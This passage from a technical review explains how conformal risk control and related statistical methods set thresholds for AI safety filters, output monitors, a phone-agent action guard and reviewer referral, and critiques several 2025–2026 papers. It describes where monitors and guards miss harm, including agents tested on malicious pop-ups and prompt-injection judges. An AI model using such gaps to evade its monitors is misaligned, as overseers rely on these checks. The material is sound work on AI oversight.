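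A deployer can also weight misses by their seriousness, as long as the loss stays between 0 and 1. The hospital might assign a loss of 1 to failing to block a request for help stealing opioids and 0.1 to failing to block a minor breach of the assistant's terms of use. The budget would then limit the average loss instead of the miss rate. If nine in ten harmful requests were minor, the filter could miss half of the serious ones, block every minor one, and still have an average loss of 5%. Separate budgets would be safer for types of error where fewer of one wouldn't make up for more of another.

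### Reporting the false alarm rate too

A filter that blocks everything meets any budget on misses, so a guarantee on misses doesn't show that the product is usable. The homework helper's operator should also report the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold. Suppose the filter, at a threshold of 0.12, blocks 260 of the 2,000 harmless messages in a separate random sample. The false alarm rate is then about 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 14.5%. This interval needs no special correction, because the operator chose the threshold using only harmful messages. If that rate is too high for a homework product, the operator needs a better filter or a larger miss budget.

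CRC can limit false alarms instead. The loss is then 1 when the filter blocks a harmless item, and the deployer chooses the lowest threshold that qualifies rather than the highest. With 1,999 harmless comments and a 1% budget, the publisher can accept up to 19 false alarms, so it sets the threshold just above the 20th highest score.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses CRC this way to monitor text as a language model produces it. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score passes the threshold, so each conversation counts as one example, and a harmless conversation gives a false alarm if any of its turns sets off the monitor. Calibrating on single messages would underestimate the false alarm rate, because each further turn is another chance of a false alarm. False alarms stayed within budget on two collections of harmful and harmless text.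 The monitor caught nearly 100% of harmful cases in one, where the filter had been trained for the task, but less than 80% in the other, a set of conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave.

Bista and colleagues tested conformal calibration as a way to limit false alarms on emails, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. Calibration cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails but doubled the miss rate, from 6.2% to 12.5%.

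A deployer can set budgets for both misses and false alarms. The miss budget determines the highest acceptable threshold, and the false alarm budget determines the lowest. If the publisher's miss budget allows thresholds up to 0.7 and its false alarm budget requires at least 0.6, any threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 meets both budgets. If the false alarm budget requires at least 0.8, no single threshold on that filter meets both.

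### Blocking risky actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies CRC to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of the proposed action, given the screen and the user's goal. The phone carries out actions that score at or below a threshold set by CRC. A second model, the Diagnostician, reviews the rest and decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider.

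The loss is 1 when a harmful action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. It is averaged over all proposed actions, including harmless ones and those the Guardian stops, so a 1% budget means that, on average, at most 1% of proposed actions are harmful and go ahead. Feng and colleagues say this budget ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but harmful actions make up a larger share of the actions that go ahead, and CRC doesn't bound that share.

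The choice of denominator affects the paper's results. Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 tasks written to provoke harm, such as sharing a password file, obeying a malicious pop-up or making an accidental purchase. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA, slightly worse than the 3.58% for AutoGLM, an existing phone agent, without the guard. As a share of executed steps, however, the guard reduced harmful actions from 6.42% to 5.34%. When Feng and colleagues added 150 harmless tasks and weighted the two sets equally, CORA's all-steps figure dropped from 4.37% to 2.19%, only because the denominator now included many steps where no harm was possible.

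The Guardian interrupted 19% of steps on the harmful tasks to refer them to the Diagnostician, and only 0.4% on the harmless ones. CRC's guarantee did not formally apply to these tests, because people wrote the tasks separately from the calibration data. The results therefore show only how the system performed on unfamiliar tasks.

A separate test used 1,075 held-out actions and a 5% budget. CRC chose a threshold of 0.952, at which 90% of actions went ahead and harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of the total. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 allowed less harm, between 0.56% and 1.86%, but let fewer actions through, between 86% and 89%. In this test, CRC let the agent act slightly more often within the budget but did not make it safer than a cautiously guessed threshold would have.

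In another part of the same analysis, however, the same threshold produced 5.67% harm with 93% of actions going ahead. Feng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The higher figures may include actions that the Guardian stopped and the Diagnostician then released. If so, about 35 of the 36 released actions were harmful. Whatever the cause, a guarantee on the Guardian's threshold covers only what the Guardian lets through. A person or model that can overrule a block adds errors that the calibration didn't include.

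### Limiting unwanted recommendations

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) used CRC to limit unwanted videos in a recommendation feed. The data came from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform whose users can flag a video with "Do not recommend" or "Report". Each user was recommended a list of up to 20 videos, and the loss was the share of that list the user had flagged. The loss is therefore graded, with one flagged video in a list of 20 counting as 0.05.

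The system drops videos whose predicted relevance falls below a cut-off set by CRC. De Toni and colleagues compared two ways of handling the gaps this leaves: leaving the list shorter, or filling it with videos the user has already watched without flagging. The experiments covered 5,657 users and more than 3 million interactions, with 15% of the single-viewing data reserved for calibration and another 15% for testing.

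The flagged share of the test recommendations stayed at or below its target with both approaches and all four models for predicting relevance. Shortening the lists sharply lowered a standard measure of ranking quality as the target got stricter, and a target of zero meant removing every recommendation. Filling the gaps with familiar videos preserved more of the ranking quality, but both approaches recommended fewer of the relevant videos.

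The guarantee failed when the system reused old videos indiscriminately. Users flagged some videos on a second viewing that they hadn't flagged on the first, so the replacements carried a risk that the calibration hadn't included. Restricting replacements to videos that the user had watched for a while the first time brought the share of flagged videos back within its limit. A safety filter that substitutes a canned answer for a blocked one could have the same problem if the canned answer is sometimes harmful.

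The argument for the guarantee also has a gap. De Toni and colleagues reason that removing videos cannot increase the flagged share, but it can. If a list has one flagged video that the model rates highly and three unflagged ones that it rates lower, raising the cut-off until only the flagged video remains increases the share from 25% to 100%. They mention the standard repair, which is to use the worst loss at any stricter cut-off, in a footnote about the order of the videos. The measured results are still good evidence that the method worked on this platform, but they come from a single dataset.

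The label is a weaker point because users rarely flag videos. De Toni and colleagues studied only the 29% of users who had flagged at least one video, and even among them, more than 95% flagged fewer than 1 video in 100. Flagging takes several taps, so many people probably skip what they dislike instead. The guarantee limits only what users flag, which may be a small part of what they don't want to see. The publisher would have the same problem if it counted only comments that readers report as harmful, because unreported abuse would not count against the budget.

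### Using the rest of the budget

CRC assumes that the next example will have the largest possible loss, which can leave some of the budget unused. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, gave a way to use what remains. For any hypothetical set of n + 1 examples, one can leave out each example in turn, choose the threshold from the others and add up the losses on the examples left out. A rule for choosing the threshold satisfies the guarantee if this total never exceeds (n + 1)α. Where CRC's total is below that limit, their method uses the difference to set a less restrictive threshold. The method needs no assumptions beyond CRC's and is never more restrictive than CRC.

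They tested it on an image classifier that can name a broader group when it is unsure of the exact class. With 50 calibration images and a 15% budget, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, closer to the budget, and the average answer narrowed from 10.77 possible classes to 8.92. Repeating the correction 500 times took up to about 140 milliseconds per image.

The gain is largest for graded losses and small calibration sets. The homework helper would gain nothing, because when every loss is 0 or 1 and no scores are tied, the unused part of CRC's budget is less than one miss, which is too little to raise the threshold.

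## Stronger guarantees for a single deployment

The homework helper's operator calibrates once. Under CRC, 48% of operators in that position end up with a true miss rate above 5%, and none of them can tell from the calibration data whether theirs is. A high-confidence guarantee limits that share to δ, a failure probability the operator picks in advance. The examples here use δ = 5% unless otherwise stated.

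### A confidence bound at each threshold

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for losses that never decrease as the threshold rises. A prediction set is a set of possible answers from a model, such as several plausible diagnoses for one scan, but the procedure works equally well for a filter. At each threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the risk, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. The operator starts at the strictest threshold, which blocks everything, then raises it and stops just before the bound exceeds α.

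Even if an operator checks hundreds of thresholds, only the bound at the highest threshold whose true risk is within the budget matters. Risk never falls as the threshold rises, so every unsafe threshold lies above this one. An operator who ends up at an unsafe threshold must have passed this one on the way, which means its bound came out below α although its true risk was α. A valid bound is wrong in this way with probability at most δ.

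For misses, the best bound is the exact binomial one, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound. At a fixed threshold with a true miss rate r, the number of misses among n independent harmful messages follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the highest r at which so few misses would still have a probability of at least δ. With 999 harmful messages and a true miss rate of exactly 5%,

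P(38 or fewer misses) = 4.4%, and P(39 or fewer misses) = 6.1%.

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the true miss rate is 4.96% with 38 misses and 5.07% with 39, so 38 is the most misses that still rule out a rate of 5% or more. The operator therefore sets the threshold at the 39th lowest score instead of the 50th, which lowers the expected miss rate from 5% to 3.9%.

The stronger guarantee leads to more false alarms. Suppose the 39th lowest score, which becomes the new threshold, is 0.10. At the old threshold of 0.12, the filter blocked 260 of 2,000 harmless messages (13%), and at 0.10 it might block 300 (15%).

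The choice of bound also affects the threshold. The table shows how many misses each rule allows among the 999 messages and how often the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 5%.

| Rule | Misses allowed | Chance of exceeding 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | 49 | 48% |
| Exact binomial, 95% confidence | 38 | 4.4% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, 95% confidence | 35 | 1.4% |
| Exact binomial, 99% confidence | 34 | 0.9% |
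| Simple Hoeffding, 95% confidence | 11 | under one in a billion |

Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1, but its simple form adds the same margin, here 3.9 percentage points, whether errors are rare or common. Using it would make an operator block far more harmless messages than necessary. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality with another inequality that stays close to the binomial. With the exact bound, moving from 95% to 99% confidence lowers the number of misses allowed by only four.

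The Clopper–Pearson bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, because misses come in whole numbers. This is why the homework helper's failure probability is 4.4% rather than 5%. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) incorrectly states that the bound holds with a probability of exactly 1 − δ.

The hospital's weighted losses, with 1 for a serious miss and 0.1 for a minor one, don't follow a binomial distribution. For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. To test whether the risk could be as high as some value R, they imagine a gambler who bets before each calibration example that its loss will fall below R. If the true risk is R, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. If the stake does grow that much, R is ruled out, and the bound is the lowest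 value ruled out. Unlike the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, this bound adapts to how much the losses vary.

These bounds assume independent examples, as noted in *Risk Control*, the guide to MAPIE, an open-source library that implements the methods. CRC needs only exchangeability. If the 999 harmful messages came from 50 children who each wrote about 20, the binomial calculation would treat them as 999 independent examples, even though they provide far less independent evidence than that.

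### Testing thresholds one by one

The publisher cares about the share of removed comments that were harmless. This share can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so unsafe thresholds may lie in several places, and a correct bound at one of them doesn't protect against the others. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such losses by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. A threshold may be used only if a test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis.

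Suppose the publisher will accept at most 20% of removals being wrong and tries four thresholds on labelled comments. Each threshold's p-value is the chance of seeing so few harmless comments among the removals if exactly 20% of removals were wrong.

| Threshold | Comments removed | Harmless among them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 4 (8%) | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 13 (13%) | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 34 (17%) | 17% |
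| 0.6 | 300 | 45 (15%) | 1.6% |

Three of the p-values are below 5%, but the publisher can't accept those three thresholds on that basis alone. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an unsafe threshold by luck, so testing more unsafe thresholds makes at least one false pass more likely. For 20 unsafe thresholds and independent tests, Angelopoulos and Bates give the probability as 1 − (1 − δ)^20, which is 64% when δ is 5%. Tests on nearby thresholds use mostly the same comments, so the real probability would be lower, but still above 5%.

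The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests. With four thresholds, each one passes only if its p-value is at most 1.25%, and none of the publisher's thresholds does.

Fixed-sequence testing does better here. The publisher chooses the order of the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Starting from 0.9, where removals are most likely to be justified, the publisher certifies 0.9 and 0.8 and stops when 0.7 fails. As with the confidence-bound procedure, and for much the same reason, no correction is needed, because the publisher can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

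The drawback is that the publisher never reaches 0.6, where the evidence is strong. A variant starts at several points and divides δ among them. With starts at 0.9 and 0.6, each test has to meet 2.5%. The publisher now certifies 0.9 and 0.6 but no longer certifies 0.8. It may use the same data to choose between the two certified thresholds, since the guarantee covers all certified thresholds at once. It would probably choose 0.6, which removes 255 harmful comments from the sample instead of 46. But it must fix the starting points before seeing the table, because choosing them afterward would bring back the problem that the correction solves.

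Statistical guarantees can apply to a filter's prompt as well as its thresholds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies the prompt given to a judge, a language model that looks for prompt injection (commands hidden in material that an AI system reads). In tests with two judges and two datasets, whenever the procedure certified a prompt, the rate of missed attacks on fresh test data stayed within the target. The targets were 10%, 20% and 30%, which are loose for a security filter.

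### The cost of searching 20,000 thresholds

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) are unusually frank about the drawbacks of a wide search in *IntroConformal*. Their method filters what vision-language models write about images. It splits an answer into separate claims, scores each claim by how strongly the model itself supports it, and deletes the low-scoring ones. The loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. Deleting a true claim can increase this loss, so they use Learn Then Test, although they call the result conformal risk control.

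They had 400 calibration prompts with up to 50 claims each, and treated every distinct score as a candidate threshold, up to 20,000 in total. When they tested each threshold separately with a 10% budget for false claims and a 10% failure probability, the bound that held for all thresholds together was 17%. They could therefore guarantee that at least 83% of the retained claims were true on average, not 90%.

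The same formulas show that more careful testing alone wouldn't be enough to meet the 10% error budget. With 400 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality adds 5.4 percentage points to the measured error for a single threshold chosen in advance. For 20,000 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, it adds 12.4 points, so the bound would exceed 10% even if the calibration set contained no false claims. Searching only 100 thresholds would still add 9.3 points. Testing the thresholds in a fixed sequence would keep the margin at 5.4 points regardless of how many there were, and could certify a threshold with a measured error of up to 4.6%.

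### What CRC can promise for such losses

An operator who only needs an average guarantee may still want to use CRC with a loss that goes up and down as the threshold changes. The danger is the same as in multiple testing. Suppose every threshold except the strictest is over budget, and the calibration errors are independent across thresholds. CRC picks the least strict threshold that looks acceptable, and adding thresholds makes it more likely that one of those over budget will look acceptable by chance.

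Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked out how large the damage can be. With n independent examples, m candidate thresholds and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = √[ln(2m) / 2n] + 1 / (2√[2n ln(2m)]).

For 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.6 with 100,000. Doubling the number of thresholds hardly changes D. A better proof couldn't remove the main term, because Aldirawi and colleagues also construct cases where CRC exceeds its budget by on the order of √(ln m / n).

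An operator can restore the original guarantee by running CRC with a budget of α − D, provided the strictest setting's expected loss is within this smaller budget. The operator therefore cannot use this method for a 5% budget with 1,000 examples and 100 thresholds. Angelopoulos's stability result can give a smaller correction, but the operator then has to estimate how stable the rule is.

Aldirawi and colleagues tested the smaller budget on an object detector, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target loss of 33%. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. Across 3,000 random splits of the data, the loss on the test images exceeded the target in 48% of splits with ordinary CRC and about 1% with the corrected version.

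CRC's average loss was close to the target, so this doesn't show that CRC failed. The correction mostly added a safety margin, and it raised the average number of objects reported per image from 5.1 to 8.7. The older repair, which replaces each loss with the worst one at any stricter setting, exceeded the target about 2% of the time but reported an average of 12.6 objects per image.

### Monitoring a model as it writes

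Schirmer and colleagues, whose CRC monitor raises an alarm while a language model is still writing, also tested a monitor that uses the confidence-bound procedure with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. Both monitors use a single threshold.

The comparison was with two versions of e-valuator, a method based on sequential testing. E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far are for a failing answer than for a successful one. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the limit on the false alarm rate, so a 5% limit gives a threshold of 20. The PAC version sets its threshold using additional held-out successes, which usually makes it less conservative.

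The first experiment used MATH, a collection of mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The score was another model's judgment of each step of a solution as it appeared. A solution counted as "harmful" if its final answer was wrong.

All the monitors kept false alarms within their limits except the anytime e-valuator, which exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers. This is probably because its guarantee requires the true ratio, which the method has to estimate in practice. At strict limits, this monitor also caught the most wrong answers, but only when it exceeded its false-alarm limit. The PAC version and the confidence-bound monitor caught about the same number, and CRC caught more than the confidence-bound monitor, as expected from its looser threshold.

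The simple monitors flagged wrong answers about halfway through, with CRC slightly ahead, while the e-valuators took much longer. This comparison somewhat overstates the simple monitors' speed advantage, because each monitor's delay is averaged over only the failures it caught, so a monitor that misses the slow, difficult cases appears faster. Still, an alarm near the end of an answer does little for a child who has already read most of it.

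The second experiment covered two collections of harmful text, FineHarm, where detection was close to 100%, and the Anthropic Red Teaming data, where it was below 80%. The filter used on FineHarm had been trained on that dataset to judge harm word by word. The red-teaming conversations were scored after each turn by Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter. All four monitors kept false alarms within their limits. CRC and the confidence-bound monitor caught the most on FineHarm, and PAC caught the most on the red-teaming conversations, but detection differed more between the datasets than between the methods.

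An ablation supports the conclusion that a monitor's performance depends on the quality of its score. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step-by-step judge with a signal that needs almost no extra computation, the lowest probability Mistral had assigned to any word fragment in the step. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, detection dropped from over 90% to around 50%. The guarantee on false alarms still held, so only a separate measurement of detection would reveal the drop.

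The homework helper's operator would rather limit misses, which the two simple monitors can also do. In another test on MATH, both kept misses within the chosen limit, though a strict limit caused many false alarms, especially for Claude. The e-valuators offer no guarantee on misses. One weakness of the simple monitors is that they use the same threshold at every step, even if scores tend to drift as an answer gets longer.

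### The worst cases

A high-confidence guarantee makes it unlikely that the average loss is over budget, but an average within budget can still include a few very bad cases. With the hospital's weighted losses, a filter that misses five of ten serious requests and none of 90 minor ones has an average loss of 5%. So does a filter that misses 50 of the minor requests and no serious ones.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two filters. It is the mean loss over the worst cases, and the deployer chooses what fraction of cases to count. For the worst 10% of these requests, it is 0.5 for the first filter and 0.1 for the second. CVaR becomes useful once the deployer has graded harms by severity. It adds nothing when every loss is 0 or 1, because a limit on either the miss rate or CVaR then also limits the other. For example, a 5% miss rate always means a mean loss of 0.5 in the worst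 10% of cases.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended CRC to CVaR. They start from a standard formula, in which w is the worst fraction, L is the loss and t is any number:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all t, of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / w.

Since CVaR is the smallest of these values, any fixed t gives an upper limit on it. The operator picks t using separate data and replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/w. If the original loss never falls as the threshold rises, neither does the new one, so the ordinary CRC rule applies. Keeping the average new loss below α then keeps the CVaR below α. But the new losses can be much larger than 1. For the worst 10% of cases, the 1 that CRC adds for the next example can become as large as 10, which makes small calibration sets much less useful. The guarantee also still holds only on average over calibration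 sets, so it doesn't solve the single-deployment problem that the confidence bounds were meant to solve.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the high-confidence version of the guarantee. A language model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, and a threshold on an automatic toxicity score removes some of them. The loss is the worst human toxicity rating among the remaining answers. Chen and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of this loss at each threshold and stop before the bound exceeds the target.

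The experiment tested three bounds on 10,000 prompts, using 60% for calibration and the rest for testing. All three kept the measured CVaR within targets from 0.15 to 0.35. The least cautious bound relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples, although the paper promises finite-sample guarantees. The other two hold at any sample size but are stricter, so the model has to write more candidates before one passes. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it supplied the automatic scores. The model needed fewer candidates when the two agreed more closely.

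Tail guarantees require a lot of data because only the worst cases carry much information about the tail. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, the margin for CVaR is Hoeffding's margin divided by the fraction of cases in the tail. With 999 examples, one threshold and 95% confidence, the margin is 39 percentage points for the worst tenth of cases, compared with 3.9 for the average over all cases. The bounds that Chen and colleagues use are tighter, but they are also limited by how few examples fall in the tail.

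Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, generalize further, to measures that give steadily more weight to worse losses instead of cutting off at one fraction. Their method needs an estimate of the whole loss distribution from separate data, and they have tested it only on simulated vehicles avoiding obstacles. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) controls CVaR when the traffic keeps changing.

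The hospital would still have to decide which fraction to protect. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no field using CVaR seems to have a generally accepted way to choose it. A smaller fraction focuses on graver harm but leaves fewer examples to judge it by. Of 999 examples, the worst tenth contains about 100 and the worst hundredth about ten. Some failures won't appear in the calibration set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models that seem safe in testing often have rare harmful outputs that would still occur at the scale of a real deployment.

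## Letting the filter pass uncertain cases to a reviewer

A filter with one threshold has to block or pass every item, even when the score barely indicates which is right. In the website's sample of 1,000 comments, 112 scored between 0.2 and 0.8. With the threshold at 0.5, those 112 accounted for 27 of the filter's 35 errors. The site could avoid most of its errors by sending these 112 comments to a moderator and letting the filter decide the other 888. This approach is called selective prediction.

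### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to classify. The rule compares three costs, which Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, sets out for a choice between two classes. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a referral. If a comment has probability p of being harmful, passing it costs pM on average, blocking it costs (1 − p)F, and referring it costs R. The cheapest choice is to

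- pass the comment if p is below R/M,
- block it if p is above 1 − R/F,
- refer it if p is in between.

If R is more than MF/(M + F), no value of p lies in between and referral never pays.

Suppose the publisher assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongly removed comment, 5 to a missed harmful one and 1 to a review. It should pass comments with less than a 20% chance of being harmful, block those above 90% and send the rest to a reviewer. If the loss from a review were more than 3.3, the publisher would do better without reviewers.

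Referring a case takes a reviewer's time and delays the response, and the reviewer can still make a mistake. A comment can wait an hour in a queue, but a nurse asking about an overdose needs an immediate answer, so the hospital would need a pharmacist on call. A child expects an answer within seconds, so the homework helper's reviewer would probably have to be a stronger model.

Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities, which filters often don't provide. A deployer can instead set two thresholds on the safety score. The filter passes items below the lower threshold, blocks items at or above the upper one and sends everything in between to a reviewer. The deployer can then use labelled examples to measure how many errors each pair of thresholds produces.

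### Why referring more can raise the error rate

Selective error is the error rate among the items the filter decides alone. The table shows selective error and the automated share for the website's 1,000 comments.

| Pass below | Block at or above | Automated share | Errors | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 35 | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 88.8% | 8 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | never | 85.3% | 3 | 0.4% |
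| never | 0.8 | 3.5% | 5 | 14.3% |

Starting from the second row, the site could refer more comments to the reviewer in two ways. It could stop blocking comments automatically, which would lower selective error to 0.4%. Or it could stop passing comments automatically, which would reduce errors from eight to five but raise selective error to 14.3%, because the filter would then decide only 35 comments.

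Referring more comments to the reviewer lowers selective error only if the filter's error rate on those comments is higher than its current selective error. The filter is wrong on 0.4% of the comments that score under 0.2, so referring them mostly removes correct decisions.

The ordinary proof of CRC doesn't cover selective error, because selective error can rise or fall as the filter refers more comments. CRC can limit automatic errors as a share of all comments, since that share never rises when the filter refers more. But a filter can keep that share low by deciding few comments itself. If the limit is 2% of all comments and the filter decides 10% of them, up to a fifth of its decisions could be wrong.

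Selective error also counts misses and false alarms together. In the second row of the table, 0.9% of all automatic decisions are wrong, but 14% of automatic removals are wrong (five of 35). A publisher that cares most about wrongful removals should set a separate limit for them.

### A procedure that certifies selective error

The publisher can certify a limit on selective error as follows.

1. Before looking at any labels, list K pairs of thresholds, and choose the risk budget α and the failure probability δ.
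2. Label a random sample of comments from the site's own traffic.
3. For each pair, count the comments the filter would decide alone and its errors among them.
4. From these two counts, compute the exact binomial upper bound on selective error, with a failure probability of δ/K.
5. Among the pairs whose bound is at most α, use the one with the largest automated share. If no pair qualifies, refer everything.

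Suppose the publisher labels 2,000 comments, lists four pairs and accepts a selective error of 2%. With δ at 5%, each bound has a failure probability of 1.25%.

| Pass below | Block at or above | Decided automatically | Errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1,500 | 6 (0.4%) | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1,700 | 12 (0.7%) | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1,840 | 18 (1.0%) | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1,920 | 31 (1.6%) | 2.4% |

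The publisher chooses the third pair, which has an automated share of 92%. The fourth pair's measured error is also under 2%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above the limit.

The exact bound applies because, for a given number of comments that the filter decides, the number of errors is binomial with the true selective error as its rate. Dividing δ by K (the Bonferroni correction) ensures that all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whether selective error rises or falls as the threshold changes.

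A deployer that wants to search more finely can use the algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It sorts the calibration examples by the model's confidence and runs a binary search for a threshold. With 2,000 examples, the search takes 11 steps, and each step's bound has a failure probability of δ/11.

### Two methods from 2026

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove essentially the same result for language models that answer when their uncertainty is low and otherwise abstain. But the algorithm they published in July 2026 differs from the one they proved correct. The published algorithm tries every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a threshold, computes each bound with the full δ instead of δ/K, and keeps the least strict threshold that passes.

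Dong and Shinnou justify omitting the correction by describing their method as fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their algorithm continues. If it did stop, it would usually certify nothing at ordinary risk limits, because the strictest threshold usually accepts a single answer. Even if that answer is correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 95%. A valid sequence would have to begin at a threshold that accepts enough answers to make passing possible.

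The experiments split each of two question sets into calibration and test halves 100 times. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B gets 27% of all questions wrong. With the exact binomial bound, the model could answer 39% of the questions at a 5% error limit and 61% at a 10% limit. With Hoeffding's looser bound, the algorithm found no acceptable threshold at the 5% limit in any split.

The average error among answered questions stayed within the limit in nearly every setting, but an average doesn't show how often individual thresholds broke the limit, which is what δ is supposed to control. In one exception, with Vicuna-13B, the algorithm found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error in those 14 averaged 5.5%. A valid guarantee can permit such a result, because a search that finds no threshold counts as a success. If a procedure finds a threshold in 14% of attempts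 and δ is 5%, more than a third of the thresholds it finds could break the limit.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) tests a system that sends easy questions to a cheap model and the rest to GPT-4. An error is a question that the cheap model gets wrong and GPT-4 would have got right. The paper compares a threshold based on the exact bound with one tuned in the usual way, by taking the least strict threshold whose measured error is within the limit. On school mathematics with a 30% limit, the system sent 37% of questions to the cheap model under the exact-bound threshold, with an error rate of 28.0%. Under the tuned threshold it sent 60%, and the error rate was 31.7%, above the limit.

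This is weak evidence that tuning fails. The result comes from a single split of the data, and the tuned threshold's error rate was computed from fewer than 700 questions, so chance could account for the excess of 1.7 points. Uddin and Bauer also searched all the calibration scores without a correction, assuming that selective error falls steadily as the threshold gets stricter. In their data, this held at more than 99% of steps.

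*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) presents a different method, SCoRE. For each new case, SCoRE computes an e-value, a non-negative number E that is large when the evidence suggests the case is safe to decide automatically. It constructs E so that the average of L × E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss from deciding the case. If the system decides only cases where E is at least 1/α, then αE is at least 1 for those cases, so the loss on each is at most αLE. The loss from automatic decisions, averaged over all cases, is therefore at most α.

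SCoRE can also limit the average loss per automatic decision in a batch, which is closer to selective error. Both guarantees hold for graded losses and need only exchangeability, whereas the binomial procedure requires independent examples and losses of 0 or 1.

SCoRE's guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets and future batches, so they don't give the publisher 95% confidence in its own thresholds. A batch with no automatic decisions also counts as having no loss, so a system could decide nothing in nine batches out of ten, get 20% of its decisions wrong in the tenth, and still meet a 2% limit.

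### Errors in the whole system

The publisher's certificate covers only the comments that the filter decides. Suppose 10,000 comments arrive. The filter decides 9,200 and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 92 errors. The other 800 go to reviewers, who get 5% of them wrong, for another 40 errors. The whole system makes 132 errors, a rate of 1.32%. With c for the automated share, s for selective error and h for the reviewers' error rate,

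whole-system error = cs + (1 − c)h.

The reviewers see 8% of the comments and make 30% of the errors. If their error rate were 20%, the whole system's would be 2.52%, above the 2% limit that the publisher certified for the filter. Selective error could also be higher than the measured 1%. If it were at the certified limit of 2% and reviewers were wrong 5% of the time, the whole system would err on 2.24% of comments.

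The publisher should measure h on comments that the filter has referred. These are harder than average, so an accuracy figure from ordinary moderation would probably be too optimistic. Referral reduces errors only if reviewers do better than the filter on the same comments. In the earlier sample of 1,000, the filter was wrong on 27 of the 112 comments in the middle range, or 24%, so reviewers with a 5% error rate would make far fewer errors. Reviewing 800 comments at 30 seconds each would take them almost seven hours.

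### When the reviewer is another model

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses CRC to decide when a model, called the Primary, should defer to a more cautious reviewer, called the Guardian. The Guardian can be a person, a model or a fixed rule. The Primary scores several possible answers. If the highest-scoring answer leads all the others by more than a set gap, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers that score within that gap of the highest.

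The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any answer minus its highest score for an answer within the gap. A wider gap can only add answers for the Guardian to choose from, so it never increases the loss. CRC chooses the smallest gap that keeps the average loss within budget.

One experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts that each have two replies. Human annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept 3,552 prompts on which helpfulness and safety conflicted. GPT-4.1 was the Primary and scored helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that always picked the reply with the lower severity rating.

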